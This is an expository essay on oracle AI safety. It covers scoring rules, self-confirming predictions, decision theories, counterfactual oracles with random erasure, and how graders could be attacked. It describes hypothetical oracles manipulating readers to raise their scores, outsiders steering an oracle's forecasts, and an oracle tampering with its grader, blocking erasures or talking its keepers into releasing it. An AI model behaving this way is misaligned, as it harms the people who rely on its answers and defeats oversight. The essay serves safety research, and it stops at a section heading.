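# Evidential and Counterfactual Reasoning in Oracle AI, and How an Oracle Can Be Manipulated Through Its Own Answers

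## What an oracle is and how its answers affect the world

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. AI safety researchers have discussed this design since at least 2005 as a way to use a very capable system without letting it act directly on the world. However, people act on an oracle's answers, so it still changes the world through them.

### Where the proposal comes from

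The Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* page credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. Bostrom (2005) made an early case for oracles in *Re: Passive AI*, a mailing-list reply to Michael Wilson. He argued that the goal of answering a question within certain limits seems easier to write down than that of remaking the world as humanity would want it on reflection. His sample goal was to find the most accurate answer possible "within 5 seconds by shuffling electrons in these circuits", consult only the listed sources, and print ten pages. People could ask such a system for medicines or for advice on building more ambitious AI, and could learn what various actions would lead to before taking any of them. Bostrom added that he had no settled opinion. Wilson thought an oracle would be much easier to build than the alternatives but still tremendously dangerous, because an oracle asked for a plan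 optimises reality with the user as the intermediary.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, reviewed methods of controlling an oracle and found considerable challenges even for such a narrow kind of AI. Much of the early discussion concerned the box, meaning the barriers that keep the system from reaching the outside world except through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed a perfect box and examined the remaining risk, which comes from the answers. A sufficiently skilled oracle might persuade its keepers to release it, or give answers whose side effects later led to its release.

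Their model is deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it maximises its reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would set it free and so earn it the maximum reward. They chose this worst case because a safeguard that holds there should also hold in easier cases. That seems a fair way to test a safeguard, but most of the arguments about oracles rely on these assumptions, which are not findings about any existing system.

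The idea is still current, though its advocates now tend to call such systems predictors. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions about it without pursuing goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, described the core of that system as "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They want to train the system so that it is highly unlikely to develop preferences at all, and they contrast this with older work on oracles, which tried to contain an existing superintelligence. *AI Safety* (September 2026) uses the predictor to supervise an AI agent within a larger system. When the agent suggests an action, such as deploying a software patch, the predictor estimates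 the likely consequences.

### Messages and scores

An oracle's message is its act of giving an answer, which has causes and effects. If the answer is "seventy per cent", the message is the event of the oracle giving that number, at a particular time, to people who will read it.

The score is the grade given to an answer, usually for its accuracy against what happened. The way it is computed matters because some formulas can reward an oracle for misreporting its own probabilities. Suppose an oracle's own probability for rain tomorrow is 70%, and the score is minus the gap between the announced probability and the result, where the result is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Announcing 70% earns −0.42 on average, while announcing 100% earns −0.30, so an oracle that maximises this score will announce that rain is certain even though it isn't certain itself.

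Squaring the gap cures this. If q is the oracle's own probability and p the probability it announces, the expected score is

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The last term does not contain p, so the announcement cannot change it. The term before it reaches its maximum of zero when p = q. In the rain example, the honest answer of 70% has an expected score of −0.21, compared with −0.25 for 90% and −0.30 for 100%. A scoring rule is proper if no answer has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other answer has a lower one. The quadratic rule also works for quantities such as prices and profits, where the best answer is the expected value.

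*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers train current large language models by minimising the negative of another strictly proper scoring rule, the logarithmic rule.

The argument for honesty assumes that q is fixed, whatever the oracle announces. This assumption is easy to miss in the weather example because a forecast does not affect whether it rains.

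### When people read the answer

Share prices, by contrast, can change in response to a forecast. In a post, Rubi and Johannes imagine a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it forecasts a rise, people buy and the price goes up. If it forecasts a fall, they sell and the price goes down, so either forecast would have turned out right.

A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists some ordinary cases: forecasts of inflation change what consumers do and therefore inflation, forecasts of crime change where the police go, and forecasts of mortality change how people use healthcare. A prediction is self-confirming when it makes the predicted outcome happen or become more likely. It can also make the outcome less likely, as when a teacher warns a student that she will fail, and the warning makes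 her study harder and pass.

Writing this down requires conditional probability. P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", is the probability of A counting only the cases in which B holds. If it rains on 30 of 100 days, and people carry umbrellas on 40 of the 100 days, 24 of which are rainy, then P(rain) is 0.3 and P(rain | umbrellas) is 24/40, or 0.6.

For an oracle with readers, the single number q gives way to a function f, where f(p) is the probability of the event given that the oracle announces p. The expected quadratic score becomes

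−(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The second term now depends on p as well. It penalises uncertainty in the event itself, and is largest when the event has a probability of 1/2 and zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. The oracle could not change this penalty when it had no influence on the event, but with influence, an oracle that maximises its score can reduce the penalty by choosing an announcement that makes the event less uncertain.

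Suppose that announcing a 50% chance of a stock market rise leaves the true chance at 50%, announcing 90% raises it to 90%, and announcing 10% lowers it to 10%. All three announcements are accurate, but the first has an expected score of −0.25 and the other two have −0.09 each, so the oracle does better by producing a boom or a crash than by leaving the market alone. The boom and the crash give it the same expected score, although they affect people very differently. Rubi and Johannes observe that making the oracle choose the better outcome for people would require giving it the right values, and avoiding that task was a large part of the reason for building an oracle.

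*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) similarly concludes that strictly proper scoring rules for yes-or-no forecasts can reward an expert for manipulating the world. The proof that these rules are proper is still sound, but it assumes that the forecast has no effect on the outcome, which is rarely true of forecasts that people use to make decisions.

When an oracle's answer affects the outcome, it is also less clear which answer is right. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy world, publishing a forecast of a company's profit changes that profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast and the oracle publicly forecasts 6, the company makes 7.8. The forecast of 6 could be considered the right answer to a different question, about what happens if nobody reads the forecast. A counterfactual oracle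 is built to answer that question, since it is scored only when nobody reads its answer. Alternatively, one might want a self-consistent answer, which is still correct after people have read it and reacted. Here that is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The two answers differ by 4.5, and asking for an "accurate" forecast doesn't specify which one is wanted.

### Two directions of manipulation

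Influence alone is no objection to an oracle, because people consult one to be informed, and hence influenced, as Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*. He locates the problem in agency, with the worry beginning when something chooses among the possible messages for the sake of their effects.

Sometimes the oracle steers its readers' choices. Hudson recounts an example from a 2010 paper by the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm on using forecasts to choose between actions. The version here uses medical treatments instead of abstract actions, and a quadratic score instead of a logarithmic one, which gives the same result. A doctor has to choose between a treatment that cures half of all patients and one that cures a quarter. The doctor asks the oracle for the chance of a cure under each, gives whichever looks better, and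 then scores the oracle's forecast for that treatment. If the oracle answers honestly, the doctor gives the first treatment, and the oracle's expected score is −0.25. If the oracle instead puts the first treatment's chance of a cure at 20% and forecasts the second honestly, the doctor gives the second. This halves the patient's chance of a cure but raises the oracle's expected score to about −0.19. The false forecast doesn't lower the oracle's score, because nobody gives the first treatment and so that forecast is never scored.

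The oracle in this story favors the worse treatment only because its score goes up when outcomes are easier to predict, and that treatment happens to have the more predictable outcome. Rubi and Johannes extend this reasoning and note that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead. This would require an oracle powerful enough to bring such a world about through its answers alone, which is a much stronger assumption than any the doctor's case needs.

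Another agent can also manipulate the oracle by making its score depend on whether it gives a particular message. Suppose an oracle must forecast a share price three months from now. Without interference, the price has an expected value of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so the best forecast is 100, with an expected quadratic score of −100 (minus the variance). A rich trader who owns a large block of the shares plans to intervene only if the oracle forecasts exactly 130. In that case, he will buy and sell at 130 in whatever quantity is needed to hold the price there until the forecast is graded. A forecast of 130 will therefore be correct and score zero. An oracle that takes this plan into account and maximises its expected score will forecast 130, and people who trust the forecast will pay 130 for the trader's shares.

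The trader never touched the oracle's code and did not need to tell it anything false. An audit of the oracle's accuracy would find no problem, since the forecast of 130 was perfect. He also did not need to hold the price so firmly. The oracle picks the forecast with the highest expected score, however small the difference, so it would have been enough to make the price somewhat steadier around 130 than it would have been around 100. He could also have made the price more erratic after every forecast except 130.

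The main question about how an oracle should reason concerns this second direction of manipulation, which can also produce the first. The oracle's message steered the buyers who overpaid just as it steered the doctor, but an outsider chose the result. An oracle that aims only for a good score can therefore end up serving the aims of whoever is best placed to affect that score. The outsider might be another AI system, and the message it wants might be a plan or a piece of software rather than a price. It may not have to wait for the oracle to answer if it can predict the message and act on that prediction.

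An outsider can manipulate the oracle this way only if the oracle counts the outsider's behaviour in favour of the message the outsider wants. Whether it does depends on how it evaluates a message before giving it.

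## Choosing an answer by what it indicates or by what it causes

To compare possible messages, an oracle has to suppose that it gives each one and estimate how likely each outcome then is. The two common ways of making this supposition can lead it to choose different messages.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains the difference with Nazi Germany's failed attempt to build nuclear weapons. If the attempt had succeeded in 1944, Hitler would probably have used the weapons. But if we suppose that Germany did have them in 1944, and keep the rest of what we know, we have to explain why nobody used them, perhaps by sabotage. In the first case we change one event and follow its consequences forward, while in the second we treat the event as news, which can also change our beliefs about what came before it.

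### The two formulas

Write S(w, m) for the score that message m earns if the outcome is w. The evidential framing gives m the value

Σ P(w | m) × S(w, m),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome w. The probabilities are the ones the oracle would have after learning that it had given m. This is the rule of evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news. The counterfactual framing gives m the value

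Σ P(w | do(m)) × S(w, m).

This is the rule of causal decision theory, which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls the academic standard. The rule has no special connection to the counterfactual oracle, which differs from other oracles in when it is scored.

The do( ) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, spells it out with a list of equations, one for each variable, in which the right-hand side causes the left. For an oracle whose data may be good or bad, the list could be:

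data quality := f(chance)

message := g(data quality, chance)

outcome := h(data quality, message, chance)

We compute do(m) by deleting the equation for the message and writing m wherever the message appears in the other equations. This can change the outcome, because its equation contains the message, but not the data quality, whose equation doesn't. On a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this means cutting every arrow that leads into the message. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), whose "oracles" are a mathematical device unrelated to question-answering AI, describes an even more literal version for programs, which is to simulate the world with the program's output signal replaced by another one.

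If d stands for the quality of the data, the two probabilities are

P(w | m) = Σ P(d | m) × P(w | d, m)

P(w | do(m)) = Σ P(d) × P(w | d, m),

with each sum running over the possible values of d. The only difference is that P(d | m) in the top line becomes P(d) in the bottom one. The evidential framing updates the oracle's beliefs about its data on the fact that it gave m, and the counterfactual framing leaves those beliefs alone.

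### A confident answer

This difference can change an oracle's choice even when no other agent is involved. Suppose an oracle must choose between wording a forecast confidently and hedging. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to its data being good. It also has a record of its own behavior, which shows that it sounds confident 90% of the time when its data are good and 20% of the time when they are bad. A forecast scores 0.9 if the data are good and 0.5 if they are bad, regardless of wording, and the grader then deducts 0.05 for confident wording.

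In 45% of all cases the oracle has good data and gives a confident message, and in 10% it has bad data and also gives one. The probability of good data given a confident message is therefore 0.45/0.55, or about 0.818. Given a hedged message, it is 0.05/0.45, or about 0.111. The expected scores follow from these probabilities.

| Message | P(good data \| message) | Evidential value | P(good data \| do(message)) | Counterfactual value |
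|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.818 | 0.777 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Hedged | 0.111 | 0.544 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

The ranking reverses because the evidential value of confident wording includes the benefit of the good data that usually accompany it. The wording does not produce good data, and its only effect on the score is the deduction. An oracle that always used confident wording would therefore average 0.65, while one that always hedged would average 0.70. The evidential oracle would still choose confident wording for any deduction up to 0.28.

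The smoking lesion problem in decision theory has the same structure. In it, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, so smokers get cancer more often. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend giving up smoking, even though this would not prevent cancer. Sjölander points out that statisticians would call the lesion a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate. In the oracle's case, the confounder is the quality of the data.

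However, if the oracle always followed the evidential calculation, it would always sound confident, and its record of 90% and 20% would stop being true. Sjölander proves more generally that if everyone in a population has accurate beliefs about that population and follows evidential decision theory, they all choose the same act. The same holds for causal decision theory. The lesion can therefore influence who smokes only if some people choose in another way. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), themselves critics of evidential decision theory, object in *Functional Decision Theory* that the smoking lesion problem treats the theory unfairly by giving its follower false beliefs.

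That complaint is reasonable for a philosophical test case but less reassuring for a machine. An oracle could have learned its probabilities from an earlier version of itself, or from human forecasters whose confidence did track their data, and then applied them to its own choice of wording. Trained predictors can make a similar mistake when they treat their own outputs as evidence.

### When the framings agree

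The two framings give the same values if no earlier factor influences both the message and the outcome. In the formulas above, P(d | m) then equals P(d). Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theories agree when everything that correlates with an act does so because the act causes it. A reader's reaction doesn't make the framings disagree, because it is an effect of the message and both framings count it.

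The two calculations also agree if someone outside the oracle supplies the candidate answers. Suppose a coin decides whether the forecast sounds confident. Good data are then equally likely under either wording, so even the evidential calculation gives 0.65 for a confident forecast and 0.70 for a hedged one. A person could replace the coin by giving the oracle a list of messages and asking what would follow from sending each, but only if the person's choice of messages carries no information about the outcome. If the person had inspected the data and added the confident version because the data looked good, the correlation would return.

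### An oracle that knows what it will say

An oracle that uses evidential reasoning to choose its own message may also be unable to evaluate the alternatives. Computing P(w | m) requires dividing by the probability of m. If the oracle is certain that it will answer "yes", the probability of "no" is zero, so the value of answering "no" is undefined.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this with an agent that has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent knows its own workings well enough to know that it will take the $5, it cannot work out what taking the $10 would be worth by conditioning on taking it. People rarely know themselves that well, but an oracle is software and might have access to its own code. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a sufficiently accurate description of the world gives probability zero to every act that a deterministic program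 will not perform.

Leaving the oracle slightly unsure of what it will say makes the division possible, but the result may be useless. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent, choosing between $1 and $100, that almost always takes the $1. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent reverse its choice, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. If it takes the $100, a cosmic ray has almost certainly hit it, so it expects that choice to leave it $900 worse off. It therefore takes the $1, which keeps its belief about the cosmic ray true. Similarly, an oracle that would say "no" only after a hardware fault would judge that answer by how well a faulty oracle does.

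A more promising fix is to have the agent occasionally take each action at random. Demski and Garrabrant say that if the agent faces enough similar choices, it can eventually learn realistic values for actions it would not otherwise take. An oracle that did this would sometimes give people an answer chosen by a random draw instead of its own reasoning, which may be tolerable for a question about tomorrow's weather but not for a medical one.

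### Noticing the inclination

Self-knowledge can also help the evidential framing. In the 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory by considering how the lesion in the smoking story leads people to smoke. Presumably it gives them a desire to smoke. Someone who feels that desire already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives them no further evidence. Philosophers call this the tickle defence because it assumes that the lesion produces a noticeable desire, or "tickle".

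The defence works for the confident oracle too. Suppose the data affect the wording only through an inclination, which the oracle can notice before it chooses and would otherwise have followed. If it notices an inclination to sound confident, it can conclude that its data are good with probability 0.818. That probability is the same whichever message it sends, so confidence is worth 0.777 and hedging 0.827. If it notices an inclination to hedge, the values are 0.494 and 0.544. Hedging is better by 0.05 in both cases, so the evidential oracle makes the same choice as the counterfactual one.

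How much this defence helps depends on how well an oracle can observe itself. The oracle has to notice its inclination, and the data must influence the wording only through that inclination. If the data also influence the wording in ways the oracle can't observe, it will still treat its message as evidence about the data and overrate confident wording. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the defence resolves the smoking lesion problem, and recommend that philosophers abandon that problem. But they also describe cases in which another agent predicts the chooser's act and perfect self-knowledge doesn't help.

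### Where the counterfactual framing loses

So far the counterfactual framing has looked safer. The best-known argument against it is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A person faces two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted this choice. If she expected the person to take only the opaque box, she put the million in it, and if she expected the person to take both, she left it empty.

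Under the evidential framing, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. Under the counterfactual framing, the million is in the box with some probability p that the choice can't affect. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

This conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Evidential decision theory favours taking one box once her accuracy exceeds 50.05%, according to *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026).

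People who take one box usually leave with a million, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Defenders of one-boxing consider this decisive. Defenders of two-boxing reply that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but flying business class doesn't make anyone rich. They add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whether it was full or empty. By Neal's count, fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

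Neal thinks causal decision theory is always right, and part of his argument bears on the tickle defence. He discusses a case in which a predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before she decides that the opaque box is empty. Under evidential decision theory, she should then take both boxes too, because her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents. The more a chooser knows about the basis for the prediction, the more closely evidential and causal reasoning agree. An evidential chooser with enough self-knowledge may therefore lose the million that made evidential reasoning attractive.

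Whether two-boxers have a bad theory or just bad luck depends partly on what we hold fixed. Sjölander asks which theory a policy-maker should teach to a whole population, assuming that people's beliefs are accurate and that the predictor is good enough for evidential choosers to take one box. With these payoffs, teaching causal instead of evidential decision theory earns people more only if it raises the chance of a two-box prediction by less than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

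The developers of an oracle are in much the same position as this policy-maker. They choose its decision rule in advance, and anyone who has studied the design can use that rule to help predict the oracle's messages. The analogy with business class looks weaker here, because the developers' choice of rule can affect what the oracle later finds in the box.

Causal decision theory also does badly against a copy of itself. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Since neither choice causes the other, an agent who reasons counterfactually expects to get $1,000 more by defecting, whatever her twin does. Both twins reason this way and leave with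 $1,000 each, whereas evidential reasoners would both cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a programmer should not use causal decision theory for an agent that will face an exact copy of itself.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses an objection by the philosopher Arif Ahmed that involves no predictor. Suppose you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and either act places a bet on the proposition that yesterday's state of the world made it inevitable that you would keep it down. Raising your arm wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Keeping it down wins $1 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. If you raise your arm, the proposition must be false, so you lose $1. If you keep it down, the proposition must be true, so you win $1.

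Keeping your arm down is obviously the right choice, but causal decision theory implies that you should raise it. The theory holds yesterday's events fixed, and whatever they were, raising your arm pays $9 more.

Kment responds that a chooser should use evidential decision theory on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her act, use causal decision theory on the assumption that they don't, and weight the two results by how likely she thinks each assumption is. An oracle that knows it is a deterministic program with a fixed input would put nearly all the weight on the evidential result. The trouble with confident wording could then return, unless the oracle could observe its own inclinations.

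### Choosing the output of a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares think both theories are wrong about what the agent is choosing. In functional decision theory, their alternative, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of every process that runs the same decision procedure. *Functional Decision Theory* compares such processes to two calculators that are both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other does too. Similarly, a good predictor has something like a copy of the agent's decision procedure in her head.

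If F is the oracle's decision procedure and x is its input, the value of a message becomes

Σ P(w | do(F(x) = m)) × S(w, m).

Functional decision theory's formula still cuts links, but it does so by intervening on the procedure, so whatever depends on the procedure's output changes along with the message. In Newcomb's problem this includes the prediction, so the agent takes one box. In the twin's case it includes the twin's choice, so the agent cooperates. The quality of an oracle's data doesn't depend on what F produces, so a functional oracle hedges and expects 0.70. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) classifies decision theories in general by which points in a causal diagram they condition on and which they intervene on.

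Functional decision theory gets the good results of both its rivals on these examples, but it is unclear how to suppose that F(x) = m when the procedure outputs something else. If the procedure outputs "yes" on this input, that is a mathematical fact, and supposing that it outputs "no" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Pearl's method shows how to trace the effects of changing a physical event, but there is no accepted method for changing a mathematical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that the agent already has a diagram of what depends on its procedure's output. They call working out such a diagram from observation "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

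Schwarz, who reviewed the paper for a philosophy journal, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thinks the theory is wrong. He doubts that this is just a detail to fill in later. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so if F output "no", the opaque box would be both full and empty. An agent could avoid this by not drawing some conclusions, but then its beliefs may no longer obey the laws of probability. It is also unclear what else should stay fixed if F answered this question differently, such as its answers to other questions.

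Schwarz also disputes that functional choosers do better. When both boxes are transparent, functional decision theory recommends taking one box even if the chooser can see the million, though taking both would gain them another $1,000. In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. The man values his existence, and he would probably not exist if the theory recommended against having children, so it recommends having them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent who would take both boxes will rarely see the million. That seems a good reason to design an agent that takes one box, but it's less convincing as advice to someone already looking at a full box.

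Reasoning about a program's possible outputs by logic alone can also fail. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about what it would get from each and acts on the first suitable one. Given enough time, it can prove that taking the $10 would get it $0, so it takes the $5, and more thinking does not correct the error. The statement it proved is true only because the agent never takes the $10, since in logic any conditional with a false "if" part is true.

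*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) tries to avoid such suppositions altogether. Its agents are uncertain about their own future behaviour as well as their environment, and they treat their own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. They can therefore account for their similarity to others using ordinary probability. But this approach is explicitly a form of evidential decision theory, so an oracle built this way would still need a safeguard against treating its own confident wording as evidence that its data are good.

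## Scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer

Neither framing protects an oracle from the trader who holds a share price at 130 whenever the oracle forecasts 130. The forecast causes the price, so the counterfactual framing, like the evidential one, treats the trader's plan as a reason to forecast 130. A counterfactual oracle avoids this trap because it is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

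A counterfactual oracle may or may not use the counterfactual framing. It is called counterfactual because its developers grade its message in a world where people never saw it.

### The erasure event

Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a design that is safe but useless. If the developers always switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer, and never grade the answer, the oracle has no reason to influence its readers or to be right.

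The proposed solution is to grade a few answers at random. Someone asks for the value of a quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle gives an answer o. With some small probability, an erasure event E then occurs, in which the system hides the answer from everyone.

If E does not happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the system shuts it down at once. Only then do people read the answer. If E does happen, nobody ever reads it. An automated system stores the answer, waits for the true value of F to arrive from a source that the developers chose in advance, and applies a proper scoring rule S. The reward is therefore

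I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward for giving the answer o is

P(E) × (the expected value of S(F, o) given E).

P(E) is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. The best answer is therefore the one with the highest expected score in the erasure cases, where nobody reads the answer and so F does not depend on o. The usual argument for proper scoring rules then applies again, and the oracle does best by giving the expected value of F given E.

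In the earlier stock market example, announcing a 90% chance of a rise makes the chance 90%. Suppose that the chance is 50% if nobody hears a forecast, and that the system erases one answer in a hundred. Announcing 90% now has an expected reward of 0.01 × −0.41, or −0.0041, while announcing 50% has 0.01 × −0.25, or −0.0025, so the oracle no longer benefits from causing a boom. It also gets no reward for persuading people to release it, because the reward is already fixed at zero by the time they read the answer.

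Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. They trained it to predict the profits of 26 companies in their toy world, where public forecasts change profits. Without forecasts, the companies earn every whole number from 25 down to 0. The network learned only from erased answers, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published answers stayed above zero, because a company that would have earned 25 earns 32.5 once a forecast of 25 is public.

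The experiment confirms the algebra in a very simple world. It can't show whether a capable oracle would refrain from manipulating its readers, because this network's only input was a company's name and it had no way to model readers.

### Two separate choices

A designer can combine either way of scoring with either way of evaluating messages. The table applies all four combinations to two earlier cases: the trader's share price, which has an expected value of 100 if he does not intervene, and the choice between confident and hedged wording.

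| When the oracle earns a score | How it evaluates a message | Price forecast | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Evidential framing | 130 | Confident |
| Always | Counterfactual framing | 130 | Hedged |
| Only after an erasure | Evidential framing | 100 | Confident |
| Only after an erasure | Counterfactual framing | 100 | Hedged |

Erasure defeats this trader because he can't react to a forecast he never sees. But it doesn't fix the problem with wording, because the system picks which answers to erase at random. Among the erased answers, confident wording accompanies good data just as often as before, so an evidential oracle still treats that correlation as a reason to sound confident.

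Armstrong and O'Rourke's derivation doesn't address this point. They argue that the expected value of F given E is the same whatever the answer was, because nobody reads an erased answer. This is true of the answer's causal effects, but an oracle that can't observe everything that shapes its answers might still treat an answer as evidence about F.

In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) made the requirement an explicit condition. His oracle has no reward function and predicts the next item in a series of observations. A special symbol in its input marks an erasure, and the oracle always predicts as though that symbol were present. The condition is that, given the history and the symbol, the next observation has the same probability whatever the oracle predicts. Armstrong expects this to hold if the set-up is well designed and leaks no information.

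In this version, the difference between the oracle's predictions with and without the symbol also gives a rough measure of how much an answer could manipulate people. For the toy company that would earn 6 if nobody heard a forecast, the oracle would predict 6 with the symbol and 10.5 without it.

### Erasure in diagrams, plans and training

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew the design as a network of arrows from causes to effects. For an ordinary oracle with readers, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from that state to the reward, so the oracle can raise its reward by changing the world. Their diagram of the counterfactual oracle is a twin network, which shows the actual world next to a counterfactual copy. The answer still affects the actual world, but the reward depends instead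 on the state of the copy, which the answer can't affect. The oracle therefore has no incentive to change the actual world.

The diagram describes incentives, so the answer can still have effects. A published profit forecast changes the profit even if nothing selected the forecast for that purpose.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, moved the erasure from the real world into the oracle's model of it, so nobody has to go without an answer. The oracle learns this model and then edits it to make a "planning world" in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events there and displays that answer on a real screen.

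The drawback is that the oracle must predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, but its records contain no such cases. Holtman points out that Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures solve this problem by adding such cases to the records. He also suggests using records of times when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer would have told them as little about the current question as a blank screen.

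Bengio and colleagues face a similar difficulty with their Scientist AI. Users could ask it for the probability of an event, assuming that the AI's output is deleted immediately. If that assumption contradicts everything in the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any number could pass as correct. Actually erasing an occasional answer looks like an easy way to avoid this, at least when going without an answer does little harm.

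In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) described the design as a form of supervised learning, in which a system learns by comparing its outputs with correct answers, called labels. On Dai's reading, an erasure means that the system has selected the current question for training. The label must come from a process that the oracle's answer can't affect, and the oracle must keep learning while in use so that it can adjust as the world changes.

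Dai credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with the same idea under another name. Christiano's essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why the selection should be random and come after the answer. If the system can't predict which of its answers will become training data, the cases it trains on can't differ noticeably from the rest, so good behaviour in training should carry over.

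The counterfactual oracle is similar to an ordinary supervised system. Everitt and colleagues note that such a system, if trained on labels that its answers did not influence, continues to act as if its answers had no influence after people start using it. The erasures preserve this behavior when new training data must come from a world where many of the oracle's forecasts have been published.

### A short list of allowed answers

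Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks from a short list of answers that its developers believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". People read the answer, act on it, and grade it afterwards. For example, the oracle might predict which company's shares will do best next week, and receive a reward of 1 if that company comes top, 0 if it comes last, and something in between otherwise.

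The oracle still has an incentive to give an answer that makes itself true, and an outsider can still reward it for choosing one company over another. The list only limits the damage. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend "top answer preserving" questions, for which the best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

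Combining several short answers can undo the protection that comes from keeping each one short. Suppose developers trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 possible answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for half the answer and another for the rest. But if they can't grade either half until they have both, each oracle could supply part of a dangerous ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the split only if the developers can check and reward each part before asking for the next.

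The restriction does have an advantage over erasure, because people can grade the answer by how well things went after they followed it. They can therefore ask questions such as which research project to fund, where success is easier to recognise than to define.

### Can anyone secure the grading?

The AI researcher Alex Turner objected to Dai's post on the grounds that an automated grader has to be a real machine. It produces a score by a physical process, not by an ideal comparison of the answer with the truth, and a sufficiently capable oracle might find a way to interfere with that process. Turner argued that making the grader very hard to hack runs into the same trouble as making a very strong box.

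Dai replied that storing the answer in memory and computing its distance from an independent label gives the oracle far less to exploit than letting people read the answer before they grade it. That comparison seems right, but Dai also conceded that training can't distinguish an oracle that minimises its true error from one that minimises the number the grader produces, as long as neither has a chance to cheat. Even the first kind of oracle could reduce its true error by breaking out and changing the label.

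The random draw also needs protection from the oracle. Under the quadratic rule, the best possible score is zero, and every published answer also scores zero, so an oracle that expected to make any error would gain by preventing erasures. Adding a large constant to the quadratic score would instead give it an incentive to cause them.

A different danger is that someone hostile controls the label, which can happen even if the oracle doesn't cheat. In a 2019 post called *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask oracles. One entrant proposed that people commit to waiting a week if the oracle's answer is erased, and then writing the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle's task is to predict that message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

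The same entrant noticed that if a hostile AI system took over during that week, it would write the message. The oracle would then predict the hostile message accurately and deliver it to people in the far more common case where no erasure occurs. Unlike the trader, the hostile system doesn't need to react to the oracle's answer, because it only needs to control what the oracle is trying to predict. Another commenter noted that the attack works only if the hostile system is willing to give something up in its own world to influence one where the erasure never happened. That condition rules out some attacks but isn't much of a safeguard.

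### Caring only about the present question

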